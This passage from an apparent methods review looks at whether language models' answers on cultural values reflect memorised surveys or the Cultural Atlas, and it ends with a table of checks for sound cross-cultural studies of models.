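The proposal is a clear improvement, but models still shaped the data. GPT-5.2 screened the questions before participants saw them, and one requirement was that models gave different answers for different cultures. The screening may therefore have removed situations where the cultures differ but the models miss the difference. Asking people to choose distinctive situations also makes the dataset unsuitable for measuring how much cultures have in common.

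### Have models memorised the surveys?

Most of the major surveys are public, so a model could have memorised their results. It could then reproduce a country's averages without being able to report anything else about that country's norms.

The direct evidence is of questionnaires in training text, not of national results. According to Didenko and colleagues, earlier work found the Big Five Inventory (a personality test) and the Portrait Values Questionnaire in training text. A model that recognises a question from these may give the answer that sounds best, but it may not have learned how Brazilians or Egyptians answered.

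The main studies' results suggest that models mostly don't repeat memorised national averages. The everyday-norms averages appeared in 2025, but the models' estimates tracked the differences between societies only weakly. If the models had been repeating memorised averages, their estimates would have matched almost exactly. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study, models answering as Americans were far more accepting of homosexuality than the published American average. Memorisation may still have helped with particular questions or countries.

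Tests that use the Cultural Atlas are more likely to draw on text that models were trained on, since the Atlas is a free website in English. A model that has learned the Atlas's sentence about presents in Indonesia would pass the question about presents even if it had learned nothing else about what Indonesians do.

Writing new questions reduces the risk but can make the answers less stable. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and Ahmad in which returning to a survey's original wording made the answers more stable. For the least stable question, the ratio of noise to signal fell from 1.45 to 0.95. A good study would therefore use both the original questions and new ones, and investigate any large gap between the two sets of answers.

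### What a sound study would check

| Problem | Check |
|---|---|
| Reversing the options moves a model's answers | Present every question in both orders and average the results |
| Models agree with a statement and its opposite | Include equal numbers of statements worded in each direction |
| A preference disappears when a neutral option is available | Run the test with and without the neutral option |
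| A finding may depend on one wording or scale | Repeat it with several, and report all the results |
| Researchers can pick the format that gives the most striking result | Register the main predictions and analyses in advance |
| Software loses or misreads replies | Save every full reply and check a sample by hand |
| An average country matches a model by accident | Compare the model with an answer that is the same for every country |
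| Many tests take their norms from the Cultural Atlas | Confirm the norms with people who live in the country now |
| Five people can easily misrepresent a country | Recruit larger, more varied panels and report how much they disagree |
| Personal views and perceived expectations differ | Ask about each separately |
| Models write and grade the test | Have people from the culture check both the answer key and a sample of the grades |
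| Models may know a published survey or website | Add unpublished questions and newly collected answers |

Several of these checks take little extra work. Didenko and colleagues put every dilemma to each model at least 30 times with randomness turned down, and a typical model gave the same answer about 99.5 per cent of the time. Reversing the options in half of those runs would have shown, without adding any runs, whether the models were choosing a value or just the second option.
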